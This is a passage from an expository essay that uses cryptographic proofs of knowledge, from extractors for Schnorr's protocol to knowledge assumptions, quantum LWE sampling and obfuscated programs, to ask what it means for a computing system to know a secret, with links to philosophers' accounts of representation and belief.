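| 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The verifier would accept either response. Neither reveals x on its own, because the verifier doesn't know r. But an extractor that has both responses to the same commitment knows that r + 2x = 6 and r + 5x = 5. Subtracting removes r and gives

x = (6 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3) = 1/8 = 7 modulo 11,

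since 8 × 7 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.

A cheat who doesn't know x can still pass by guessing the challenge correctly. Suppose the cheat guesses that it will be 2 and chooses the response 9 in advance. The commitment then has to satisfy 2^9 = commitment × 13². Since 2^9 leaves a remainder of 6 and 13² leaves a remainder of 8, the cheat can use 18 as the commitment, as 18 × 8 also leaves a remainder of 6. The verifier accepts if the challenge is 2, but the cheat can't answer any other challenge.

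The chance of guessing correctly is 1/11, which is the knowledge error. A prover who passes more often than this must be able to answer at least two challenges for some commitment, and two answers are enough to calculate x. In practice, the number of steps before the powers repeat has dozens of digits, so a guess has almost no chance of being correct.

### Why the verifier can't do what the extractor does

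Lecture notes from Stanford raise the question of why the verifier can't get the secret from the prover if an extractor can. The extractor can rewind the prover. It records the reply to challenge 2, returns the prover to the moment after it sent the commitment 8, and sends challenge 5 instead. The verifier is in a live conversation, so it gets only one reply to each commitment. If it asks for another run, the prover picks a new r. Each run gives the verifier a new equation but also a new unknown, so the equations never determine x. If the prover used the same r twice, it would reveal the secret.

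We can also see why the protocol reveals nothing to a verifier who picks challenges at random. The cheat's method produces complete conversations that the verifier would accept, such as 18, 2, 9, without using x. If the challenge and response are both random, these conversations have exactly the same probabilities as genuine ones. The verifier could therefore have written them alone, like the reporter at home. The live conversation still convinces the verifier because the prover had to send its commitment before it knew the challenge. (A verifier that chose its challenges in some other way would need a separate argument.)

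Lindell describes zero knowledge as a property of the prover that protects it from a cheating verifier, and the guarantee of extraction as a property of the verifier that protects it from a cheating prover. The extractor must have some advantage over the verifier, such as the power to rewind the prover, because if it could get the witness from one ordinary conversation, the verifier could too. Notes from UT Austin give the same explanation.

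The extractor is a way of stating what the prover would have replied to other challenges, so nobody has to carry out the rewinding. Chalmers similarly thinks that what a system computes depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. We can rewind an ordinary program by copying its state and running it again, but returning a quantum machine to an earlier state can be impossible.

Some details of the definition are a matter of choice. Goldreich (1998), in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, objects to measuring the extractor's running time by its average. He sees no reason to treat a machine that takes 2^n steps with probability 1/2^n as fundamentally different from one that takes 2^(n²) steps with the same probability, yet the first has a small average and the second an enormous one. He proposes setting a fixed polynomial limit on the extractor's running time.

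Goldreich gives an extractor for a Hamiltonian cycle protocol with n rounds and two possible challenges in each. The extractor tries both challenges in every round. If the prover can answer both, the two answers together reveal the cycle. If it can answer neither, the verifier will reject. If it can answer only one, the extractor sends that challenge and goes on to the next round. A prover that can answer only one challenge in each round passes with probability at most 1/2^n, so the extractor always recovers the cycle from any prover that passes with higher probability. Later work by Barak, Lindell and Vadhan shows that, under a strong cryptographic assumption, some proofs of knowledge don't meet Goldreich's stricter standard.

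In *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (2006) identify another problem that averages caused in their earlier work. Suppose a prover privately tosses a coin. After heads it always convinces the verifier, and after tails it does so with probability 1/2^n. It succeeds more than half the time, so extraction should be fast. But an extractor that happens to work with the tails version may need about 2^n steps, which makes the average running time exponential. For problems with checkable witnesses, the solution is to try many versions of the prover in parallel and abandon attempts that take too long.

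### Proving an ability

Know-how needs a different definition, because it covers many instances. Bellare and Goldreich (1992) give one in *Proving Computational Ability*, and credit Moti Yung with first discussing proofs of this kind of ability. The prover claims it can solve instances drawn at random from some collection. As before, passing the verifier's test counts as proof only if an extractor with access to the prover could solve the instances itself, in time that depends on how often the prover passes.

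Their examples use a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function on strings of n binary digits where each string is the output for exactly one input. In the simplest test, the verifier sends a random string and asks which input produces it. This single question is a proof of ability with no error. However, the prover may be able to undo the function for only a tenth of all strings, so an extractor that receives just one string might fail. The definition therefore lets the extractor ask for other random strings until it gets one it can solve.

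A stronger definition requires the extractor to solve the instance it receives. The test for this gives the prover 2n random strings, and the prover has to undo all of them. When n is 100, a prover that can undo only half of all strings passes with probability 1/2^200. So a prover that passes reasonably often can undo more than half, and an extractor that receives a new batch of 200 strings can use the prover to undo at least one of them.

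A prover might have this ability because it has enormous computing power or because it knows a trapdoor, a secret that makes the function easy to undo. Bellare and Goldreich also mention special hardware with the trapdoor wired in. The owner of such a device can undo the function for any string, and so can an extractor with access to the device, though the extractor might be unable to get the trapdoor out. Having the ability is therefore different from knowing the secret behind it.

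The definition is close to Ryle's view of know-how, and it reverses the order of the intellectualists, who put knowledge of facts first. Bellare and Goldreich show that proofs of knowledge are a special case of proofs of ability, in which the collection contains only one instance, so knowing a witness means being able to solve one problem.

This would satisfy a defender of step 5 who thinks know-how is only a reliable ability. If a box factors products of random primes, someone with access to the box can factor them too. The number field sieve, the buggy sorting program and a table produced by chance all qualify, so we can't use the definition to determine whether the box did any solving.

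### What the definition counts as knowledge

When applied to single answers, the definition makes the second half of step 6 almost trivial for a box that prints witnesses. The verifier only has to check the witnesses, and the extractor only has to query the box and copy its output. It doesn't matter whether the box searched for the witness, looked it up or received it through a cable, so steps 3 to 5 become unnecessary.

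Nor does it matter whether the box believes anything. Rapaport (2014) suggests that if we count a true proposition in a computer's database as one of its beliefs, and count the belief as justified when the computer deduced it from stored axioms, then a computer can have justified true beliefs. Cryptographers don't need any of this, or even a stored copy of the secret. Suppose a program for the toy protocol contains only a list of responses to the commitment 8, for challenges from 0 to 10:

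3, 10, 6, 2, 9, 5, 1, 8, 4, 0, 7

The program uses the list without calculating the secret exponent. The number 7 happens to appear as the last response, but nothing marks it as the secret. Yet the extractor can calculate the secret from any two entries, so by the definition, the program knows it.

Like Goldman's reliabilism, the definition doesn't require reasons, only that the machine succeed often enough. But reliabilists require beliefs, and the definition doesn't. If a verifier could check the date, the definition would also credit Albert with knowing when Queen Elizabeth died, because he gives the date when asked, even though he lacks confidence in it.

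The cryptographic definition places knowing and lucky guessing on a scale of how much work extraction takes, whereas philosophers usually want a line between them. The box that guesses a factor of 8051 at random prints its guess unchecked, but an extractor can keep running it until 83 appears, which takes 88 attempts on average. If the knowledge error is zero, the definition doesn't distinguish this box from one that knows the factor, except that extraction takes more attempts. For a 260-digit number with two equally long prime factors, extraction from a guesser would take roughly 10^130 attempts, so calling this knowledge has no practical consequences.

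Block complains that some versions of the Turing Test stipulate that the test is infallible by defining intelligence as passing it. Bellare and Goldreich avoid this mistake by defining passing a test separately from yielding a witness, so a cryptographer has to prove for each protocol that a witness can be extracted from a machine that passes. The knowledge error bounds how far the test can be wrong. But passing and yielding a witness are both behaviour, so Block's deeper objection, that behaviour leaves out how a system works, applies to this definition too.

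The definition also doesn't cover uncooperative machines. A program could contain the factors of RSA-260 but never answer any question. Since it never convinces the verifier, the extractor doesn't have to succeed. Bellare and Goldreich accept this because they want to capture the knowledge a prover demonstrates, rather than everything it knows. For the same reason, they don't let the extractor see the prover's private data, although some earlier definitions did. Demski's reading program, by contrast, could find the factors in the uncooperative program's memory.

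If witnesses are easy to find, the extractor can ignore the machine and find them itself. A test that accepts everyone would count as a proof of knowledge. By this definition, a rock would know a factor of every even number, and if P = NP, it would know a witness for every NP instance that has one. In the toy version of Schnorr's protocol, anyone can find the secret by trying 11 exponents, so everyone knows it in this sense.

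This follows naturally from the idea that a message conveys knowledge only if its recipient could not feasibly have computed it. If you already know everything you can easily compute, being told any of it can't teach you anything. But this view brings back a limited form of logical omniscience. We would have to say that the people in Stalnaker's example know the factors of 1591 before they have tried to find them, if the search is easy enough.

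"Easy enough" also covers a wide range of running times. Suppose that for an instance of length 1,000, a proof takes 1,000 steps and extraction takes 1,000^5. Both numbers are polynomial in the instance length, but if the proof takes one second, extraction takes more than 30,000 years. It would be odd to say that the prover knew the secret all along. Halevi and Micali (1998), in *More on Proofs of Knowledge*, propose a stricter definition, under which the prover spends about as long on the proof as it would on extraction. They argue that earlier definitions concentrated on the verifier and paid little attention to the prover.

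They also say that their definition makes it meaningful to ask about one specific prover. This is useful for judging a real box, because the usual definition relies on an extractor that works on every prover. But we still have to decide what counts as the prover. Suppose Jones, the chess player who copies grandmasters' moves, passes Schnorr's test by relaying messages to someone who knows the secret. An extractor that can rewind both people will recover the secret, but one that can rewind only Jones won't, because the other person will refuse to answer a second challenge for the same commitment. Under this definition, the pair knows the secret, but Jones knows it only if we count the other person as part of him.

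## Valid outputs from which the secret cannot be extracted

When the box prints the factors of 8051, an extractor only has to copy them. Other systems output something that seems to require a secret, without revealing the secret. For example, someone can produce a hard factoring puzzle without knowing its factors. About one in 240,000 numbers with 260 digits is the product of two 130-digit primes, so someone who writes down a million random 260-digit numbers will produce about four such puzzles. They won't know the factors, or even which of the numbers are the puzzles.

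This wouldn't work if valid objects were so rare that random choice would never produce one. Cryptographers have often assumed that anyone who efficiently produces an object of some very rare kind must know the secret behind it, which they call a knowledge assumption. It is useful when a prover sends a single message and receives no challenge, because an extractor then can't try a second challenge. The extractor instead receives the inputs to the prover's program and any random numbers the program used, and may be designed for that particular program.

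### Knowledge of exponents

Ivan Damgård proposed the first such assumption in 1991, for an encryption system meant to stay secure even if an attacker can get other messages decrypted. If attackers can make a valid encrypted message only by knowing what it contains, they learn nothing new from having it decrypted.

In Damgård's assumption, a program receives g and g^a, where a is secret, and outputs a pair (C, Y) with Y = C^a. The assumption is that every efficient program that does this has an efficient extractor that receives the same inputs and outputs an exponent c with C = g^c.

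We can use the arithmetic from the toy version of Schnorr's protocol, powers of 2 with remainders after division by 23. Let a = 7, so the program receives 2 and 13. If it picks c = 3 and raises both numbers to that power, it gets 8 and 12. This is a valid pair, because 8^7 leaves a remainder of 12. The program knew c but didn't need to know a.

Producing C alone would not show knowledge of its exponent. The square of any number that isn't a multiple of 23 is a power of 2 in this arithmetic, so we can square 7 to get 3 without knowing that 3 = 2^8. Only 11 of the 121 pairs of powers of 2 are valid, one for each C, and in a group large enough for real use, a random pair would almost never be valid. Someone who could work out from 13 that a = 7 could raise 3 to the 7th power and get the valid pair 3 and 2, still without knowing the exponent 8. But working out a is a discrete logarithm problem,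 which cryptographers believe is hard for ordinary computers at realistic sizes.

The case for the assumption is therefore that nobody can think of another way to produce a valid pair. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor asks how people could discover that an assumption like this is false. Anyone who doubts that factoring is hard can answer a public challenge by factoring a published number. Knowledge of exponents doesn't fit any of Naor's three categories of assumptions that such challenges can test. A program that prints valid pairs wouldn't refute it, because the assumption allows such programs as long as each has an extractor. A doubter would have to show that every possible extractor fails for that program.

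### A valid pair with neither exponent

In 2004, Bellare and Palacio showed in *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols* that a related assumption is false if discrete logarithms are hard. Satoshi Hada and Toshiaki Tanaka had used that assumption to argue that a three-message zero-knowledge protocol was secure.

In this version, the program receives g, A = g^a, B = g^b and X = g^(ab), and has to output C and Y with Y = C^b. There are two obvious ways to do this. The program can pick c and raise either g and B or A and X to that power. The assumption was that these are the only ways, so an extractor could always find a c such that either C = g^c or C = A^c.

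Bellare and Palacio's program multiplies the given numbers to get C = gA and Y = BX. Here are the values for a = 7 and b = 3.

| Number | Value | As a power of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g | 2 | 2^1 |
| A | 13 | 2^7 |
| B | 8 | 2^3 |
| X | 12 | 2^10 |
| C = gA | 3 | 2^8 |
| Y = BX | 4 | 2^2 |

The pair is valid because 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. In this arithmetic, 3 equals both 2⁸ and 13⁹, so an extractor would have to output 8 or 9. The program uses neither number.

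That makes it seem unlikely that an extractor exists. To rule one out, Bellare and Palacio showed how to use any such extractor to find a. If the extractor outputs 8, we subtract 1 and get 7. If it outputs 9, we subtract 1 to get 8, then find the number that, when multiplied by 8, leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 11. This is also 7. Someone who has only g and A can set this up by choosing b and calculating B and X, so an extractor would give us an efficient way to compute discrete logarithms. If discrete logarithms are easy, however, the assumption is true, because the extractor can calculate the exponent itself.

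Bellare and Palacio repaired the assumption by requiring only that the extractor find two exponents, c₁ and c₂, with C = g^c₁ × A^c₂. For their program, both exponents are 1. The repaired assumption implies Damgård's original one, in which they found no weakness. They also corrected a small flaw in the zero-knowledge protocol and recovered its security under the new assumption.

We would naturally say that their program knows how it made C but not the exponent 8. The failed assumption didn't allow for this, because its list of ways to make a valid pair was incomplete. Nobody has proved that the repaired list is complete. Step 4 of the inference from output to knowledge has a similar weakness, because it depends on our having thought of every way to get a correct output.

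### Sampling without the secret

A quantum computer can produce valid objects without leaving any trace of the secret. The known examples come from the learning with errors (LWE) problem. Each instance consists of public multipliers and the slightly altered results of multiplying them by a secret number. Suppose the secret is 12 and the multipliers are 17, 58, 90 and 33. We multiply each by 12 and keep the remainders after division by 101, which are 2, 90, 70 and 93. We then change some of them by 1 and publish 3, 89, 70 and 94. The problem is to find the secret from the multipliers and the published results.

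In this toy case, we could try all 101 possible secrets. Real instances have many secret numbers and many equations, and cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve them efficiently. Valid lists are also rare. At most one in about 12,700 lists of four numbers from 0 to 100 is within 1 of a correct list in every place, and the proportion is negligible at realistic sizes. So choosing the secret and the errors first seemed to be the only way to produce a valid list.

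*Quantum Oblivious LWE Sampling and Insecurity of Standard Model Lattice-Based SNARKs* (Debris-Alazard, Fallahpour and Stehlé, 2024) gives an efficient quantum algorithm that outputs a valid list of LWE samples without being left with the secret. The algorithm starts with a superposition of all possible secrets and errors and computes the corresponding lists. Measuring the list immediately would also leave it with the matching secret, so it first resets to zero the memory that holds the secrets. It then measures the list, which is valid for some random secret.

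The difficult step is erasing the secrets without disturbing the lists. An older approach computes the secret from each list, which requires solving LWE efficiently. An extractor could use the same solver, which would make the sampler pointless. Debris-Alazard and colleagues adapted a later algorithm that needs no solver when there are enough equations.

Proving that the sampler doesn't know the secret requires a definition of not knowing. An ordinary program doesn't know the secret if no efficient extractor, given the program, its input and its random coin tosses, can find it with non-negligible probability. But a quantum measurement has no list of coin tosses to give the extractor. An earlier definition gave the extractor whatever was left in the machine after the measurement. Debris-Alazard and colleagues instead give it access to the machine throughout the run, as long as this hardly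 disturbs the machine. They prove that the two definitions agree for machines that measure only at the end, as theirs does. After the measurement, the rest of their machine's memory contains only zeros, so the extractor would have to find the secret from the multipliers and the list, which is exactly the LWE problem.

The secret appears in the calculation, but only in a superposition with all the others. Nothing singles it out until the measurement, and by then it is no longer in memory, so it would be very hard to argue that the machine knows it.

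The result refutes an assumption behind several SNARKs, which are short proofs of knowledge that a prover sends in a single message. Their designers used the assumption to show that a successful prover must know a witness. Many people expected these systems to resist quantum computers because they rely on problems related to LWE. Debris-Alazard and colleagues emphasise that they broke the arguments for the systems' security but not the systems themselves, and that another argument may work for some of them.

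Damgård's assumption has a quantum counterpart that also fails. In his setting, a quantum extractor could compute the exponent with a version of Shor's algorithm. *Quantum Money from Abelian Group Actions* (2023) considers a different setting, in which discrete logarithms may be hard even for quantum computers, and proves that the analogous knowledge assumption is false wherever they are hard.

In *Single-Round Proofs of Quantumness from Knowledge Assumptions*, Arabadjieva, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2024) used this difference between ordinary and quantum computers to design a test that a quantum computer can pass but, under their assumptions, an ordinary one can't. A simplified version uses a function for which exactly two inputs produce each output y. The machine has to send y and a string d, not all zeros, whose 1s mark an even number of the places where the two inputs differ. If the inputs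 are 0110 and 1011, they differ in the first, second and fourth places, so 1100 is acceptable because it marks two of those places, but 1000 isn't because it marks only one.

A quantum computer prepares a superposition of all inputs paired with their outputs and measures the output to get y. It then measures the remaining superposition of the two inputs that produce y in a way that reveals d but neither input. The verifier has a trapdoor for finding both inputs, so it can check the answer. An ordinary computer can easily get y by picking an input and computing its output, but under the assumptions it can't do much better than guess whether a given d is acceptable.

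Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth*, adapts the test to quantum circuits with very few layers of operations. The verifier secretly chooses whether to check that y is valid or to check d. An ordinary computer that calculates y honestly always passes the check of y and passes the check of d about half the time, so it passes about three quarters of the time overall. Gheorghiu shows that, under his assumptions, no ordinary computer can do noticeably better, while a quantum computer almost always passes. One assumption is that any ordinary program that outputs a point near a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, must know the nearest lattice point. Gheorghiu notes that this is false for quantum algorithms, which is partly why he can base the test on it. So even if a valid output shows that an ordinary computer has this knowledge, the same output may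 not show that a quantum computer has it.

### One answer but never two

Quantum provers also make extraction harder in interactive protocols. The extractor for Schnorr's protocol rewinds the prover to a saved state. Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh (2014) explain in *Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* that saving a quantum state would mean copying it, which quantum mechanics forbids in general. The extractor can't just ask the same prover for another response either, because measuring one response can destroy what the prover needs to produce the next.

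Dominique Unruh found a partial solution in 2012. It applies to protocols that, like Schnorr's, have only one acceptable response to each challenge once the prover has sent its commitment. Once we know that the response is acceptable, measuring it tells us nothing more, so the measurement does limited damage. The extractor can then run the prover's steps backwards and try another challenge. (A quantum computer could calculate Schnorr's secret anyway, but protocols based on other problems can have the same structure.) Unruh's method doesn't cover the protocol about relabelling graphs, because a graph with symmetries allows several acceptable responses.

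Ambainis and colleagues showed that this restriction is necessary, at least when certain oracles are available. In their "pick-one trick," an oracle gives a cheating prover a superposition of all pairs of a challenge and an acceptable response to it, for some commitment. When the verifier sends, say, challenge 5, the prover uses another oracle to shift the superposition towards pairs that contain 5. The prover then measures it, which destroys the superposition, and sends the resulting response.

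This prover can respond to whichever challenge it receives. But Ambainis and colleagues prove that it would have to use the oracles a huge number of times to obtain two different pairs for the same commitment. They also show that the prover can't efficiently find the witness, which two acceptable responses would reveal. The prover therefore passes a test that works as a test of knowledge for ordinary computers, even though it can't efficiently find the witness.

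This shows that a proof of security for protocols of this general kind would need methods that, unlike Unruh's, stop working when everyone has access to the same oracles. It doesn't show that any protocol in use is insecure, because no one has such oracles.

The trick also creates a problem for the idea that a machine's knowledge depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the prover responds to challenge 5. It would have responded to challenge 2 if the verifier had sent that instead. We can get both responses from an ordinary program by rewinding it. No efficient procedure can get both from the quantum prover, even though it could have given either one. Someone who thinks that know-how is an ability can say that the prover knows how to answer every challenge, but it doesn't follow that the prover knows the witness.

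Later constructions avoid rewinding. *On the Construction of Trapdoor Claw-Free Functions with Certifiable Key* (2026) cites a 2025 result that if LWE is hard for quantum computers, every problem in NP has a one-message proof of knowledge that is secure against efficient quantum provers. The prover and verifier both use a public string generated in advance. An extractor generates this string itself and keeps a secret key to it, so it can find the witness from a single message. The paper also describes a 2021 method that gives an extractor a similar power when the parties use an idealised hash function.

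### A secret inside an obfuscated program

Critics of knowledge assumptions objected more generally that extraction would require reverse-engineering any program an attacker might write. Bellare and Palacio considered this a fair criticism, though their counterexample doesn't address it. *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2016, first presented in 2014) showed that this reverse-engineering is impossible for some programs if a certain kind of obfuscation exists.

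An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Let f be a one-way function. (More precisely, a random key e selects f from a family of such functions.) If f is extractable, then for any efficient program that outputs some f(x), an efficient extractor can find an input that gives that output. Attackers often have side information, perhaps from other parts of a larger system, so a useful definition gives the program and the extractor the same side information and requires the extractor to work whatever this information turns out to be. In their argument, Bitansky and colleagues use an obfuscated program as the side information.

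1. The original program contains a secret number k. When it receives e, it uses k to calculate a random-looking x from e, and then outputs f(x). An attacker who has only the obfuscated version can run it and always get a valid output.
2. Now consider a second program. In place of k, it contains a "punctured" version of k, which gives the right x for every key except e. For e, the program simply stores the correct output, y = f(x).
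3. With a little padding, the two programs have the same size, and they give the same output for every key. So nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.
4. Suppose an extractor could find a suitable input from the obfuscated version of the original program. It must succeed on the second program almost as often. Otherwise we could tell the two apart by running the extractor and checking whether f turns its answer into y.
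5. But the punctured k gives no usable information about x, so to anyone who has the second program, y looks like f of a random number. An extractor that succeeded here would be inverting a one-way function, which is infeasible.

So no efficient extractor works on the original program either, even though that program calculates x. Bitansky and colleagues describe x as "actually known, but only by an underlying obfuscated computation."

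When they wrote, the known ways to build such an obfuscator depended on strong assumptions about mathematical objects called multilinear maps. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai described a construction based on better-studied assumptions. Roughly, these assumptions are that certain systems of noisy linear equations are hard to solve, that a very simple generator can produce random-looking output, and that certain elliptic-curve problems are hard. A quantum computer could solve the elliptic-curve problems, so this construction would not hide x from a quantum extractor.

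The argument doesn't refute Damgård's original assumption, which lets the extractor have its own side information. If the attacker receives an obfuscated program, the extractor may receive the readable version, including k. But the argument affects how other researchers state their results. Gheorghiu, for example, claims security only against provers without arbitrary side information, and cites Bitansky and colleagues as the reason.

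### When side information is limited

Bitansky and colleagues also construct functions for which extraction provably works when the side information is within a length limit fixed in advance. They start with a generator that turns a random n-bit seed into a string y of 2n random-looking bits. They then ask the extractor for any program of at most n bits that prints y, rather than for the seed.

Such a program is hard to find from y alone. Almost no truly random string of 2n bits has one, by the same counting argument as for tables of factors. If we could find short programs for the generator's outputs, we could distinguish them from truly random strings, which the generator is designed to prevent. But if an attacker's program prints y and has at most n bits, including its side information, then it is itself a program of the required kind, and the extractor only has to copy it. The length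 limit matters because it leaves no room in the side information for a full copy of y.

Checking the extractor's answer still means running the program, which may take a long time. Bitansky and colleagues solve this by adding a short proof that the program prints y. This version is secure under relatively standard assumptions, such as a strong form of the assumption that LWE is hard.

The extractor in this construction finds only the program's own code and never has to find the seed. Cryptographers can use this to prove that protocols are secure, but it is a very weak kind of knowledge, because every program contains its own code, whether or not it can do anything with that code besides run it.

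### Does the obfuscated program know x?

By the test that Bitansky and colleagues apply, the obfuscated program doesn't know x, because no efficient extractor can find x from the obfuscated code alone. By Damgård's version, the program does know x, because his assumption lets us choose the extractor after the program, and an extractor that contains k can calculate x. The tests differ only in whether the extractor has to work with the same information as the attacker.

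We could instead ask whether the program uses x. The original program calculates x and then applies f to it, and a different x would almost certainly have led to a different output, so by this test it knows x. The second program gives the same output without calculating x for the key e, so it doesn't know x.

Once both programs are obfuscated, nobody can efficiently tell which is which. So if the test by use is right, there can be a fact about whether a program knows x that we couldn't discover even with its complete code and a record of every step it takes. We would have to know how someone made the program. A defender of the extraction test will see this as a reason to reject the test by use, but must then say that a program can calculate a number, rely on it and still not know it.

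It is also unclear whether the obfuscated program still calculates x. The obfuscator guarantees the same outputs, but it may rearrange the steps so thoroughly that none of them recognisably corresponds to x. Even if one does, the program can only turn x into f(x). It can't report x or answer other questions about it, whereas the program that stored enciphered factors together with their key could use the factors to answer other questions. On the view that a belief must be available for reasoning, the obfuscated program therefore has at most a small part of what it takes to believe anything about x.

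## When a state inside a computation represents the solution

While a box factors 8051 by trial division, one of its memory cells holds the number it is currently trying. The cell held 79, which isn't a factor, and now holds 83, which is. It seems natural to say that the cell represents a factor of 8051, and since nobody has obfuscated this box, anyone who opens it can read the cell. But a reader with a suitable key can also find 83 in a waterfall, so a theory of representation has to explain how the cell differs from the waterfall.

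### Carrying information about a fact

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an answer based on probability in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Roughly, a state carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is 1 given the state, and lower without the state. If a doorbell rings only when someone presses the button, its ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Under this definition, information cannot be false.

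Mathematical facts cause the same problem here as they did for sensitivity. The probability that 83 divides 8051 is 1 whatever the box's memory contains, so no state can raise it. We can avoid this problem by letting the input vary. Suppose the box sets a flag whenever 83 divides the number typed in. Across all possible inputs, the flag carries the information that the input is divisible by 83.

The cell that stores the input also carries this information, because if it holds 8051, then 83 certainly divides the input. Dretske distinguished two ways of carrying a fact. The flag carries it in digital form, because nothing more specific about the number follows from the flag. The input cell carries it in analogue form, as part of the more specific fact that the number is 8051. Dretske tied belief to the digital form, so on his account a box that merely stores 8051 has no belief about its factors.

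But digital form isn't enough for representation. A flag that nothing reads carries its information just as well as one that controls what the box prints. In later work, Dretske also required the state to have the function of indicating the fact. Whether it has that function depends on how the system came to use it.

### What a state is for

For Ruth Millikan, what a state represents depends mainly on its use and history. In one of her examples, a honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance that varies with the nectar's direction and distance, and other bees fly to the place it indicates. Natural selection preserved the dances and the responses because they led bees to nectar when the dance matched its location. On Millikan's account, this is why the dance represents the nectar's location. A dance that sends bees to an empty field still represents nectar there, but falsely.

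In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that, roughly, a state represents a fact if its correlation with that fact, or its matching structure, helps explain how the system performs a task that natural selection or learning has shaped it to perform. A trained neural network can meet this condition, because training strengthens whatever improves its performance.

On these accounts, if a memory fault replaces 8051 with 7387, the input cell misrepresents the input, because its function is to match what the user typed. In a table of factors, the entry 83 beside 8051 represents a factor, just as the cell in the trial-division box does, because the builder put it there to match that number. So a state can represent the answer even if the system did nothing to solve the problem.

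A table produced by chance has no history of selection, so its entries represent nothing at first, even though they are all correct. They might come to represent factors if people kept the table because its answers were right. The buggy sorting program's cells do not have the function of tracking factors until someone starts relying on the program for factoring. Two identical programs with different histories could then represent different things. This will seem implausible to anyone who cares only about what a program can do now.

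### The queen that comes out early

A program may also act on a rule that none of its states represents. Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's complaint about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The complaint helped predict the program's play, because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to the rule "I should get my queen out early." Dennett holds that we may attribute beliefs to a system when they help us predict what it does. By that standard, a box that reliably factors new numbers knows how to factor, because we predict its answers best by assuming that it does.

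Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what inside the program could make such a description true. He describes several possibilities:

- The program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no good move for the others. It also prefers aggressive moves, which are scarce early in the game, so it reaches the queen too soon.
- The program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them to draw out the queen. In this case, early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal.
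- The program contains an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. It follows the instruction but doesn't represent it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it without representing a rule about stretching.

Cummins calls the first kind of information control-implicit because it depends on which step the program has reached. His simplest example is a fault-finding program that checks an appliance's capacitors only after verifying the power supply. If the program is checking the capacitors, the power supply is fine, although no memory cell records this. Similarly, a box that uses trial division, trying primes in order, reaches 83 only if no smaller prime divides 8051, so 83 must be the smallest prime factor, but the box never stores this fact.

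The second kind is domain-implicit, because it depends on the program's surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" lead to Cummins's house only because of the local streets and where people park. Similarly, if a box that uses only the difference-of-squares trick succeeds because the tester always chooses numbers whose factors are close together, its success depends on the tester's habits.

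Cummins thinks a state counts as a belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. A chess program's record of the current position may qualify, but the instructions it follows don't. He even says that a skill stops being knowledge when it turns into instructions that a system simply executes. This contradicts step 5 for an ordinary factoring program, which follows its method without representing it. The program might still represent the factors it finds. Someone who agrees with Ryle will reply that know-how is following a method well.

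The program's code may be stored on the computer's disk, but Cummins points out that the software running the program reads the code, while the program itself doesn't. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* also distinguishes representations in a system from representations for it. So finding a written description of a factoring method inside the box isn't enough to show that the box knows the method. We also have to ask which part of the box uses the description, and for what.

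### How quickly the information can be used

David Kirsh compares representations by how much computation a system needs to get information out of them. For example, "the fifth root of 3125" represents the number 5 less explicitly than the numeral "5" does, because the reader has to work out the root. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), he proposed that information is fully explicit when the system can extract it in constant time.

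On this view, the numeral 83 in a box's memory represents a factor explicitly, while 8051 represents the same factor much less explicitly. How explicit a representation is depends on the system, since someone who has memorised the powers of 5 gets 5 from "the fifth root of 3125" almost at once. Demski's L-knowledge also takes into account how much work reading takes, but the program that does the reading can come from outside the system.

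Other philosophers disagree about whether the right test is speed of access or whether the system contains a definite structure that stands for the information. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) combines the two: it requires such a structure but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. Both requirements are useful for solvers. If only quick access were required, a box that recalculates a factor very quickly each time would count as storing it, and if only a structure were required, so would a box that stores only 8051.

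### Ascribing beliefs to any computation

Philosophers developed most of these accounts for animals, people or simple programs. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers arbitrary computations, including ones that work in ways no human would recognise. He wants to define when a question-answering system is better informed than any computation of limited complexity. He says he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief, so he works with beliefs instead.

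His rule is to consider every reasonable procedure for ascribing beliefs to a computation, without assuming that any one of them gives its real beliefs. One procedure is to assume that the computation is pursuing a goal. If a program takes a chess position and outputs a move, we can assume that it is trying to win and work out what it would have to believe to choose that move. It might believe that Black will win a certain line of play, or that a pawn is worth three turns of development. If we instead assume that the program is trying to play like a human, we get beliefs about what humans would do.

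Another procedure is to check how the output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for 113327, which is prime, but "would have" output 0 if 113327 had been composite, we can say that it knows 113327 is prime. But 113327 could not have been composite, and Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this kind of supposition precise. We could instead check what the program outputs for other numbers, but we would then have to decide which numbers are relevant, as safety theorists do.

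The main restriction is that the ascription must not do the "hard work" itself. This restriction is close to Aaronson's lesson about the waterfall and rules out a procedure that takes a stored 8051, factors it, and credits the box with the result. Christiano admits that it isn't clear what counts as reasonable and calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition. He relies on examples for guidance.

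It can be hard to tell whether a state represents the solution. Suppose a program predicts events by simulating, atom by atom, a room with a person called Alice in it. The simulation determines a great deal about Alice, but to extract it, someone has to work out which groups of atoms make her up. Christiano hopes that finding such a correspondence is not much harder than finding the simulation in the first place. If it is much harder, most of the knowledge about Alice seems to come from whoever finds the correspondence.

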